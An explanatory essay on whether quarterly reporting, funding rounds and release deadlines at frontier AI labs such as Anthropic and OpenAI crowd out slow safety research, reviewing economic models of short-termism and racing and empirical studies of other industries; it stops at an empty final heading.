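# Quarterly reporting, fundraising and the time safety research needs at frontier AI labs

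## What the mismatch claim says and the terms it uses

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They work to short deadlines. They have to close funding rounds, release new models before their rivals do and, if their shares trade on a US exchange, publish their finances every three months. Some of the research meant to keep their models safe takes years. The mismatch claim is that these deadlines crowd out that research.

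Two events in late 2026 show the contrast. On 19 November shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the company now faces pressure from shareholders to turn its technology into profit. Two weeks later, Lindsey (2026) described a change at the company's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long pursued a full understanding of how the models work, but it now gives more of its effort to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

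The order of events does not show what caused the shift. Lindsey dates it to "the past year", and Anthropic did not file its first, confidential papers for a listing until 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Lindsey's reasons concern the behaviour of current models and do not include money. That omission is weak evidence, because a company's own researchers would probably not write that investors had rushed them. The dates still rule out the simplest explanation, that the listing came first and the change of plan followed.

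### How the deadlines work

Quarterly reporting means that companies listed in the US must publish financial results every three months. A company files a short report within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of its first three quarters, depending on its size, and an annual report covers the fourth. Most large companies also hold a call with stock analysts, who have already published forecasts of revenue and profit. When results miss those forecasts, shares often fall the same day, which reduces the value of executives' pay because much of it comes in shares. Accounting rules add to the pressure by requiring US companies to count most research spending as a cost in the quarter when they spend the money, regardless of when the benefit arrives. A three-year research project therefore lowers profit in all twelve quarters, though its benefits may not arrive until later, if at all.

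A company enters this regime by filing a prospectus (S-1) with the US securities regulator, which it must do before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October and says that no public market for the shares existed before the offering.

Private companies raise money in funding rounds, in which chosen investors buy new shares at a negotiated price. Rounds have no fixed dates, but a company has to close one before its cash runs low, and a lab that buys computing power on a large scale spends cash quickly. Disappointed investors can lower a lab's valuation in a round without any quarterly report. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors wanted less than the company had expected, and it cut the plan to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according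 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The smaller round was still open on 1 December.

Private labs often quote run-rate revenue instead of audited results. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a lab that takes in $2 billion in July has a run rate of $24 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an investor conference that the company's run rate had grown 20% between June and July (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). At that pace, revenue would be about nine times as high after a year. One good or bad month changes the run rate a lot, so it is more volatile than the figures in a quarterly report.

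Internal revenue targets are harder to observe because outsiders learn of them mainly through leaks. Managers set a figure for the year and give each sales or product team a share of it, and budgets and bonuses may depend on the result. These targets can constrain a private company as much as a listed one. A company can also adopt some of the habits of a listed company well before it lists. OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company" in April 2026, Friar said, for instance by measuring revenue the way a listed company must (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

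Release cadence means how often a lab ships a new model. Competition influences it most, because business customers can often switch if they find a better model elsewhere. Once a lab has fixed a launch date, any delay in training reduces the time left for testing. Releases and investor meetings can also fall close together. For example, Friar described OpenAI's push into financial services and other industries on 8 September, and the company unveiled a ChatGPT for banks two days later.

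### Which labs have public shareholders

Five frontier labs matter most here, and by December 2026 four of them answered to public shareholders, directly or through a parent company.

| Lab | Company whose shares trade | Trading since |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | August 2004, as Google |
| Meta's AI lab | Meta | May 2012, as Facebook |
| xAI, also called SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 12 June 2026 |
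| Anthropic | Anthropic | 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | None | Expects to list in the first half of 2027 |

The two newest listings each set a record for the amount raised. SpaceX, a "rocket and AI company" (Ruwitch, 2026, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*), raised about $75 billion, then the most ever (Popa, 2026, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*). Anthropic later raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

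These dates limit what quarterly reporting can explain. By early December 2026, Anthropic had not completed a full quarter as a listed company, and OpenAI had no public shareholders. Neither lab filed public quarterly reports during most of the years in which people have accused them of neglecting safety. ABC News noted in June 2026 that OpenAI still had not told the public how much money it was making. Older evidence about these two labs is therefore evidence about fundraising and competition. Quarterly reports could have affected the labs in those years only by leading them to prepare in advance, as with Friar's "good hygiene".

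Alphabet and Meta did report every quarter throughout. But most of their revenue comes from advertising, and adding or cutting a few hundred safety researchers would barely affect their results. That could shelter the researchers, but it could equally leave them exposed if the parent company wants AI products quickly to defend its advertising business.

OpenAI's leaders have said that going public has drawbacks. When the company announced its own confidential filing in June, it said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", without naming the plans. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Chief executives of AI labs rarely link safety to a listing on the record. Safety is also a convenient explanation for delaying a listing, and the disappointing funding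 round suggests that OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty gives directors legal protection for funding slow work but does not specify how much to fund. Axios expected that some investors might value the shares lower because of the duty.

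### The slow work

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Training, rather than a programmer, produces a model's inner workings. They take the form of model weights, which are learned numbers without labels. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an ambitious hope for the field, which is to read a network the way people read a computer program. One obstacle is that a network stores more concepts than it has separate places for. A single unit therefore takes part in several unrelated computations, and some of the connections between concepts are interference, which either doesn't help the model's answers or makes them worse.

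Work on this obstacle shows the pace of the research. Anthropic's researchers had earlier seen many apparently idle connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and suspected interference but had no further evidence. To study it, Turner and colleagues went back to a single-layer network, where they could score each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps. Commercial models have dozens of layers, so whatever works on the small network has to be tried again on large ones, and by then the lab is selling a newer model.

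Evaluation infrastructure is the tests, tools, staff and outside access needed to measure what a model can and will do. It can take years because somebody has to check that a test measures what it should, train people to run it, negotiate access for outside testers, and replace the test once models score too high for it to tell them apart. Some parts take less time. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, in the filters that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom the company pays to find jailbreaks. Anthropic called this "a research problem" on which progress might be hard to predict, and set a deadline of 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as complete on 6 October,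 almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work, but the case suggests that a well-defined testing tool can be built within a year.

Anthropic publishes that roadmap alongside its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable.

Security hardening means changing hardware, software and working practices to make a lab's models harder to steal or tamper with. The weights most need protection, because anyone who copies them has the model. Some changes are quick, such as stricter logins. Others have to wait for new chips or data centres, or require hundreds of researchers to give up convenient access to the models they work on every day. If no theft or tampering occurs, outsiders can't tell whether the security worked or the lab was lucky.

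### The claim in three premises

Set out as an argument, the mismatch claim runs as follows.

1. People who must meet a financial or product deadline gain most from results that investors or customers can see before it.
2. Interpretability, evaluation infrastructure and security hardening are slow, and outsiders can hardly see how much of this work a lab does.
3. Managers therefore move people or computing power away from it.

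The deadlines labs face are for showing growth, in revenue or in the abilities of the next model. Investors have not insisted on quick profit from AI. In June 2026, ABC News noted, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all losing money because of the cost of building AI, and investors were still eager to buy their shares. Investors may take heavy spending on computing power as a sign of growth, but they usually don't see spending on a safety team that way.

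How long work takes is also separate from whether outsiders can see its progress. Investors will wait years for a rocket if they can watch the test flights. Slow safety work is vulnerable when outsiders can't tell a lab that does it well from one that only talks about it. A public goal with a date, like the jailbreak project, removes part of that problem.

The step to what managers do is the hardest to test. A safety team can grow every year and still fall behind if the rest of the company grows faster, so its headcount alone is weak evidence. Work can also shift within safety research. Lindsey's team is still doing safety research, and if a deadline did change its work, it displaced long-term research. The main difficulty is that the claim compares what a lab did with what it would have done under looser deadlines, which nobody can observe. Economists who face this problem with other companies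 look for a natural experiment, a rule change or chance event that can stand in for random assignment. Such events are scarce because there are so few frontier labs.

### Other explanations for the same facts

The mismatch claim is about short-termism, which means giving up a larger later gain for a smaller one that shows sooner. The later gain has to go to the company itself, and interpretability research may well provide one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody can see inside. He thinks better interpretability could open up such high-stakes uses. A lab that dropped the research to hit next year's revenue target would then lose money in the long run.

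At least four other explanations would leave a lab with too little slow safety work:

- Competition: a lab with patient owners would still hurry if a rival could take its customers or its lead.
- Externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the company: if strangers would bear most of the harm from a stolen or misbehaving model, even an owner who planned to hold the shares for fifty years might spend too little on preventing it.
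- Expectations about AI: people who think powerful AI is a few years off have good reason to drop research that needs ten, and Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* records that many at the company have long thought very rapid progress likely.
- Disappointing research: a team may abandon a long-term programme because its methods did not work.

These can all be true at once, but they need different remedies. Half-yearly reports, which President Trump called for in 2025, would help only if quarterly reports are causing the damage. They would do nothing about a race between two labs or about harm to strangers.

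The interpretability case shows how hard the possible causes are to separate. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn on 1 December 2025, a year before Anthropic's. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe a move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems where they can measure progress. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, had by then reported every quarter for 21 years, so no new listing caused that change. Two labs with such different owners probably turned for shared reasons, such as the state of the research or how quickly models were improving. This is evidence against Anthropic's listing as the cause, but much weaker evidence against quarterly reporting in general, because Alphabet was under that pressure the whole time.

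## Economic models of short deadlines and slow work

Many economists used to dismiss the idea that a stock market could make companies short-sighted, because a share price depends on all the profits that investors expect, including distant ones. If a company announces a good plan to modernise its factories, its share price should rise at once. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that even a trader who sells soon afterwards gains from the plan. On this view, a manager who cares about the share price has good reason to protect slow work that is worth its cost.

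The argument assumes that investors know what the company is doing. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) drops that assumption but keeps investors rational. In its model, managers damage their companies even though they don't fool investors.

### Borrowing from next year

In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part. Nobody can see the two separately, so investors use total earnings to guess how much of any change will last. The manager can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms, for instance by skipping an investment that would have paid well. Investors can't observe the borrowing. The manager will sell a fraction f of their shares at today's price and keep the rest.

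Let r be the yearly return that shareholders require, and w the weight that investors give to the latest earnings when they forecast later ones. The manager goes on borrowing until one more dollar of earnings today costs the company this much next year:

(1 + r)/(1 − f) × (1 + fw/r)

A manager who sells no shares will give up at most 1 + r dollars of next year's earnings to show one more dollar now, which is the best limit for the company. If r is 10%, w is 0.3 and the manager sells a fifth of the shares, the formula gives a limit of 2.2. The manager will then give up as much as $2.20 of next year's earnings for that dollar, even though giving up more than $1.10 destroys value.

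Investors expect this and subtract the usual amount of borrowing from the earnings they see. They make the same deduction for a company that hasn't borrowed, so it looks weaker than it is. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do better if managers stopped inflating earnings and investors stopped correcting for it, but then any single manager could gain by starting again.

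Stein gives several reasons to care about today's share price besides selling shares: the threat of a takeover, pay that depends on the share price, and the need to issue new shares. A company with little cash has to think about the price it will get at its next share issue, and expecting that issue is enough to distort its decisions now. The model therefore applies to a private lab between funding rounds as well as to a listed one.

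But the model applies only to spending that investors can't identify, so managers are least likely to cut plant and equipment, which show up clearly in the accounts. At a frontier lab, this protects data centres much better than researchers' time.

Michael Jensen, an economist who defended pressure from the stock market, offered two pieces of evidence against this worry. Start-ups such as the biotechnology company Genentech had high share prices while they were losing money, and share prices tended to rise when companies announced new investment. Stein replied that investors learn little from the current earnings of a company whose main product doesn't exist yet, so w is low and the manager has less to gain from inflating them. He also argued that managers who reject all but the most profitable projects will announce only very good ones, so the share price should rise after an announcement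 even if they are investing far too little.

The start-up reply only partly fits AI labs. Their investors tolerate losses but watch revenue closely, so a manager would want to inflate revenue. In Aghion and Stein (2008), a firm's choice between growth and profit margins depends partly on which of them the stock market is watching. If AI investors shifted their attention from growth to profit, safety teams might be pressed to cut costs instead of helping with launches.

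The theory predicts two opposing effects for Google DeepMind. Having a rich parent company reduces its need to raise money, which lowers the pressure, but investors read a mature company's earnings closely, which raises it. Stein gives one suggestive case, the chip maker Analog Devices, which funded outside start-ups. From 1985 an accounting rule required it to count their losses in its own earnings. Its yearly investment in them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing. The company could have had other reasons for the cut, and in-house research also reduced its earnings.

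### A worked example

Suppose a lab can move staff from a safety project to a product release. The move adds 8 to this quarter's revenue and costs the company 12 later, so the company loses 4 overall. Investors see the revenue but not the move. They read strong revenue as a sign of lasting growth and raise the share price by 2 for each unit above what they expected, or 16 in total. The manager puts weight a on today's price and 1 − a on long-run value, and makes the move if

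16a > 4(1 − a), that is, if a > 0.2.

A manager who gives today's price a little more than a fifth of the weight will therefore harm the company.

Stein's point is that investors learn to expect the move, so the extra 8 no longer surprises them and the price doesn't rise. But a manager who leaves the safety staff alone reports 8 less than investors expected, and the price falls by 16. The threshold is still 0.2. If the manager makes the move, the company loses 4 without getting even a temporarily higher share price.

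If investors could see that staff had been moved, they would lower the price by 4, and no manager would gain from the move. If they find out with probability q, the threshold for a rises to 0.2/(1 − q). At q = 0.5, a has to exceed 0.4. At q = 0.8 the threshold reaches 1, so even a manager who cares only about today's price has nothing to gain. Public goals with dates could help by raising q, and founder voting control might help by lowering a.

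### What more frequent reports change

Stein's model takes the timing of reports as given. *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012; final version 2014) examines what happens when companies report more often. In its model, a manager receives private news about business conditions and then chooses a quick project, a slow project or neither. Both projects cost the same. The slow one is worth more in both good and bad conditions, but the quick one brings in more cash in the first period. Investors can see how much the company spends but not which project it chose. Some shareholders will sell after the first period and the others after the second, and the manager acts in the interests of both groups.

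If the company reports only after the second period, the manager never prefers the quick project, however impatient the shareholders are, because there is no early report for it to improve. If the company reports after each period, the first report affects the price that early sellers get, so the manager chooses the quick project once shareholders are likely enough to sell early.

Impatience alone doesn't turn a manager away from the slow project. When investors know everything the manager knows, the manager always prefers the slow project, because the share price already includes its later profits. Gigler and colleagues accept this old objection for a fully informed market, but they dispute that such a market exists. A lab's managers know far more than its shareholders about whether a research programme is promising, and they could hardly publish everything they know without helping rivals.

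Frequent reports also do some good. When the only report comes late, some managers invest in projects they privately expect to lose money, because investors can't tell these managers from those with better projects. An early report discourages more of them. If shareholders are patient enough for the slow project to survive, Gigler and colleagues find that frequent reporting is better. If not, regulators have to weigh the bad projects it prevents against the value it destroys. But in the experiment in *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, frequent reports modestly increased short-termism and didn't reduce overinvestment.

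Gigler and colleagues doubt that paying managers for long-run results would be a lasting remedy. Today's shareholders want people who buy their shares to believe that the manager is patient, but once buyers believe it, those shareholders gain if the manager acts impatiently. To rule this out, they would have to make a binding promise to future shareholders, whom nobody can yet identify.

Going public may change less than the reporting rules suggest for labs that already update investors often. Quarterly reports would add detail and legal force to figures like OpenAI's one-month growth in run-rate revenue, but wouldn't make them more frequent. Switching to half-yearly reports would likewise change little if labs kept volunteering monthly numbers.

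### Work that is easy to measure

Short deadlines can also displace slow work when no share price is involved. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who divide their attention between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their best-known example is teachers' pay. Critics of bonuses for test scores feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover.

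In the model, giving more attention to one task can make it harder for an employee to attend to another, so a bonus for measured work can draw attention away from unmeasured work. If risk is not a concern, the best bonus for one more unit of measured work is the value of that unit minus the value of the unmeasured work that the employee drops to produce it. Suppose the measured unit is worth 10, and to produce it the employee drops half a unit of unmeasured work worth 30 a unit. The formula gives 10 − 15 = −5, so the employer should pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure some of the work well and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus.

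It is easy to check whether a team met a launch date or revenue target, but much harder to tell whether an interpretability researcher spent the year well. A lab that rewards easily measured work should expect less of the work that is hard to measure, even if it has patient owners and never needs to raise money. Much depends on how far researchers work on safety because they care about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people willingly do some work without a bonus, and a fixed salary leaves that willingness intact.

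They also suggest that an employer put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong incentive for the first doesn't draw effort away from the second. For a lab, that would mean a safety team that managers can't borrow from before a launch. But the problem can return within the team if the lab sets measurable safety goals, because researchers then have reason to prefer work that counts towards them. The recent turn towards measurable problems in interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind fits this theory, but it also fits the simpler possibility that researchers learn more from such problems.

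### When the harm falls on outsiders

This version of the worked example changes two numbers. The move still adds 8 to revenue, but the company later loses only 6 and outsiders lose 20. A perfectly patient company, with a = 0, gains 2 and makes the move, even though the company and outsiders together lose 18.

This is an externality, since the share price doesn't include the harm to strangers, even though markets do reward distant profits here, as the objection says. Better-informed investors wouldn't prevent it, because they would see a profitable decision and raise the share price by 2.

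The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same weakness in the AI market. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many possible victims are not customers, such as people whose faces appear in sexual images that someone else made with AI.

The standard remedy is to make the company pay for the harm it does to outsiders. In the example, a patient company would stop once it had to bear more than a tenth of the outsiders' loss. An impatient manager is harder to deter because the payment also comes later. Even if the company had to pay the full 20, a manager whose *a* is above about 0.53 would still make the move. Legal liability therefore deters short-sighted companies less.

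Liability may not change how much a lab invests in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a company that sells other businesses access to its model and is liable for some of the accidents. In one case, the company charges those businesses higher fees, and everyone then earns the same profit and invests the same amount in safety as before.

### Racing against other labs

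*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The "enmity" between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it finds this as bad as a disaster.

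If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a limit of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With three teams and both μ and e equal to 1, safety is one third and the chance of disaster is two thirds. Removing one team lowers that chance to one half. Keeping all three but either halving e or doubling μ lowers it to one third. The model does not include investors or financial deadlines.

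Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With three teams, the chance of disaster rises from two thirds to three quarters if each team learns its own capability, because a weak team then knows that it has to take risks to win.

The model is simplified to one race with one winner, and teams choose their safety level only once. Real labs release AI models repeatedly and may win back lost customers within a few months.

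*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, more of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed when more companies are in the race. Above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

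*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, restraint can last as an equilibrium but racing can't. In between, either outcome is possible. More patient companies find restraint easier to sustain, so short-termism can make a race worse even if it didn't start it.

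Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when labs can hide new capabilities for longer, because a lab that breaks the truce can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results probably differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use information about rivals to decide how much risk to take, but not to maintain a truce.

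*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the hurry among three competing labs comes from impatience and how much from the race. By Gan's calculation, a lab would accept one more month of delay only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by at least about 8.3 percentage points, on Gan's measure of accumulated risk. Discounting of future profits accounts for 0.25 of these points, harm to the other labs for 0.50, and the contest for commercial leadership for 7.5.

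The large share Gan attributes to competition depends on the assumed discount rate and racing speed, so it isn't decisive. The discount rate is 3% a year, which describes very patient owners, and Gan attributes to the contest whatever discounting and harm to other labs don't explain. With a rate of 20% a year and the same racing speed, those two causes would together explain 5 points, leaving about 3.3 for the contest. Gan also fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, so the split covers how fast labs develop AI but not how many people they take off safety work.

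*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some direct evidence on behaviour in a race. In its laboratory game, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. People in a game have much less to lose than a lab does, but the result suggests looking first at labs that have just lost ground to a rival.

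### Telling the explanations apart

The two remaining explanations don't require bad incentives. In the first version of the example, the safety project is worth 12 to the company. If the project has only a probability p of delivering that benefit, a perfectly patient company will move the staff when 12p is less than 8, that is, when p is below two thirds. The probability may be low because the research is going badly, or because powerful AI is likely to arrive before the research is finished. The company's next step would help to distinguish these reasons. Researchers who think time is short should switch to safety work that finishes sooner, while researchers whose method failed might start another slow programme.

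A stock market listing, a funding round and a rival's launch can all fall within a few weeks of each other, so the timing of a single cut to safety research is weak evidence of what caused it. Comparisons between labs, and between kinds of safety work within a lab, are more useful.

| Explanation | When and where slow safety work should lose staff or computing power | What would count against it |
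|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reporting | Around a listing and before results, mostly in work that investors can't see | Equal cuts at labs that publish no quarterly results |
| Fundraising | Before a funding round, especially at a lab short of cash, with some recovery afterwards | Equal cuts at labs with plenty of cash and no round ahead |
| Competition | Soon after a rival's release, especially at a lab that has fallen behind | Equal cuts at a lab with a secure lead |
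| Externality | At all times, even under patient owners, mostly in work that protects outsiders | Equal cuts to work that mainly protects the company itself |
| Belief that powerful AI is near | When the lab's forecasts shorten, with staff moving to faster safety work | Continued funding for other research that would finish just as late |
| Failed research | After poor results, in the same line of research at several labs | Cuts to programmes that were producing good results |

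## What studies of other companies found

Economic models show how a short deadline could lead managers to give up slow work that is worth its cost, but not how often managers do this or how much they give up. Researchers have studied these questions at companies very different from frontier AI labs, including American firms of the 1950s and 1960s, British firms around the 2008 financial crisis, technology start-ups and drug makers.

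### What executives say they would do

The best-known numbers come from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), for which Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 executives on how they deal with earnings targets. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target. More than half would delay a new project, even if the delay cost the company a little value. To make earnings less volatile, 78% would give up at least a small amount of long-term value, according to *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a rule proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets.

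Executives had little to gain by telling academics that they would sacrifice a "small amount" of value to meet a target, which makes their answers more believable. But the survey recorded intentions, which nobody checked against budgets, and the "small amount" could be trivial. The answers also can't show the separate effect of quarterly reporting, because a company that reported once a year would still have a target to meet.

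### When reporting rules changed

To isolate the effect of frequent reports, researchers need to compare companies that had to start reporting more often with similar ones that didn't. The United States had both between 1950 and 1970. The SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970, but some stock exchanges asked for quarterly reports sooner. In 1929, the New York Stock Exchange asked its companies to commit to quarterly reports, and about 90% of its active domestic companies were complying before 1955. The American Stock Exchange didn't press its companies to do the same until 1962.

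Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia*, compared the change in investment at companies that had to report more often with the change over the same years at companies whose schedule stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that hits both groups equally, such as a recession. Yearly investment at the companies that had to report more often fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets relative to the other group, and the fall lasted at least five years. The companies had invested about 9% of their assets a year on average, according to the trade magazine CFO, so a typical company with $1 billion in assets would have cut its investment from $90 million a year to between $71 million and $75 million.

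Kraft and colleagues tested whether investment fell because the new reports exposed wasteful spending, and two results fit short-termism better. First, companies' productivity and sales growth both declined, whereas cutting only waste should have let them produce as much as before with less. Second, the cuts came mainly in industries where investment takes longer to pay off, and companies didn't make similar cuts to inventories and other assets that pay off quickly.

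The study's main gap is research spending, because the data on it were too poor to use. The result covers only fixed assets such as plant and equipment, and it doesn't fit Stein's model very well. The model predicts that managers will be least willing to cut spending that investors can see in the accounts, which includes spending on fixed assets. Kraft and colleagues argue that investors may see the spending but can't tell whether it will pay off, and that a few poor quarters could convince them it won't.

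From 2007 until November 2014, Britain required listed companies to publish statements between their half-yearly reports. In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2021) compared companies that had to start publishing these statements with companies that had already reported quarterly by choice. They found almost no effect on capital spending, research and development, or intangible assets, either when the requirement began or when it ended. The result held when they left out 2008 to 2010, when the financial crisis could have distorted it.

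The British and American results probably differ mainly because of what the reports contained. British companies only had to describe their financial position and any important events. Nallareddy and colleagues checked company websites and found that the share publishing both sales and profits every quarter fell from 16% in 2005 to 8% in 2010. In the model by Gigler and colleagues, an early report hurts slow projects because it reveals early cash flow. A manager has much less to inflate in a paragraph saying that trade has been steady. Nallareddy and colleagues also found no effect among companies that published figures, but there were few such companies, and many had chosen to publish.

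The two periods also differ in how much pressure companies faced. By 2007, chief executives lost their jobs sooner than in the 1960s, activist hedge funds were pressing companies for changes, and investors held shares for less time. Pressure was already high, so one more statement may have added little. Removing the rule was also a weak test, because by October 2016 only 45 companies, 9% of the sample, had stopped reporting quarterly. Those companies tended to lose coverage by stock analysts.

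Investment totals can also miss smaller distortions. Ernstberger and colleagues (2016) found that mandatory quarterly reporting in the European Union led companies to change their operations to improve earnings, for example by cutting discretionary spending. Nallareddy and colleagues doubt this result, partly because the study's database divided a company's half-yearly profit in two when it had no quarterly figure.

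Neither country's evidence closely fits a listed AI lab. A lab on the Nasdaq has to publish full accounts every quarter, so the old American evidence is the closer match on what the reports contain. The British evidence is more recent and, unlike the American study, covers research spending, which showed no cut.

### Going public

A stock market listing changes much more than the number of reports a company publishes. It also brings in cash, new shareholders and the threat of a takeover, and it lets employees sell their shares. Comparing a company before and after its listing can be misleading, because companies often list just after a great success, and their later inventions might have been less impressive even without the listing.

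*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares US companies that went public after filing to do so between 1985 and 2003 with companies that filed in the same period but withdrew. Companies don't withdraw at random, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing. A company was more likely to withdraw if the market fell after it filed, and the fall had little to do with the quality of its research.

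Bernstein found that going public hardly changed the number of patents a company produced, but their quality, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% compared with companies that stayed private. Many of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The newly listed companies kept pursuing innovation by hiring new inventors and buying patents from elsewhere, but they relied less on their own long projects.

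Short deadlines are only one possible reason. Inventors with newly saleable shares could afford to leave, and a company with cash from a listing may find it sensible to buy technology. But Bernstein found a smaller decline in quality where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove, which suggests that fear for their jobs influenced some managers. The method measures the effect only for companies whose decision to list depended on the market, so it provides little evidence about companies so eager to list, or so attractive to investors, that two bad months in the market wouldn't have stopped them.

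In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist used accounting data to match listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested more and responded more strongly when new opportunities appeared. Kraft and colleagues put the gap in investment at about 3.7% to 6.8% of assets. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which is the pattern short-termism would produce.

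That comparison depends on private owners being patient. Many of the private companies had a few owners who also ran them and, unlike a private AI lab, didn't depend on a new funding round every year or so. The study also can't rule out that companies that choose to stay private differ from public ones in ways the accounts don't show, and it covers investment in general rather than research.

Listing may even increase research spending. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used US tax returns, which provided a far more representative set of private companies. It found that listed companies invested more overall, especially in research and development, and that companies shifted their investment towards research after listing. Companies can raise money on a stock market for risky work that a bank won't lend against. These findings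 seriously weaken the claim that listing generally reduces research spending. But they are consistent with Bernstein's finding if listed companies spend more on research while choosing less original projects, and the mismatch claim is mostly about which projects a lab chooses.

### Research that takes many years

Cancer medicine may be the closest parallel to slow safety research. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) starts from the fact that trials take longer for some patients than for others. To show that a drug extends life, a company has to wait until enough patients have died. This happens fairly soon with advanced cancer, but can take well over a decade with early cancer and even longer with a drug meant to prevent the disease.

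Companies ran far more trials on patients with advanced cancer, even though treating or preventing the disease early could save many more years of life. This may just be because early cancers are scientifically harder to treat, so Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers, where regulators often accept an earlier sign that a drug works, such as the disappearance of cancer cells. Companies didn't avoid slow-moving blood cancers in the same way. Publicly funded trials were also less tilted towards patients with short life expectancies than privately funded ones. Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

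This is strong evidence that companies neglect slow research, but impatience may not be the cause. Drug makers usually file for a patent before trials begin, and a patent lasts 20 years from filing. A trial that takes 15 years leaves only five years to sell the drug without competition, and even a perfectly patient company would avoid it. The study can't cleanly separate this effect from impatience. The estimate of lost life also depends on assumptions about how well the missing drugs would have worked.

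An AI lab has a similar problem if it spends six years developing a safety method that works only on models its customers stopped using four years earlier. As with blood cancer, an early and reliable sign of success might make slow safety work easier to fund. An unreliable sign could do harm by making a method look successful when it isn't, as when a drug shrinks a tumour without extending the patient's life. Safety researchers would need to know that progress on their measure predicts safer models, and they often don't know this.

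### The case that short-termism is overstated

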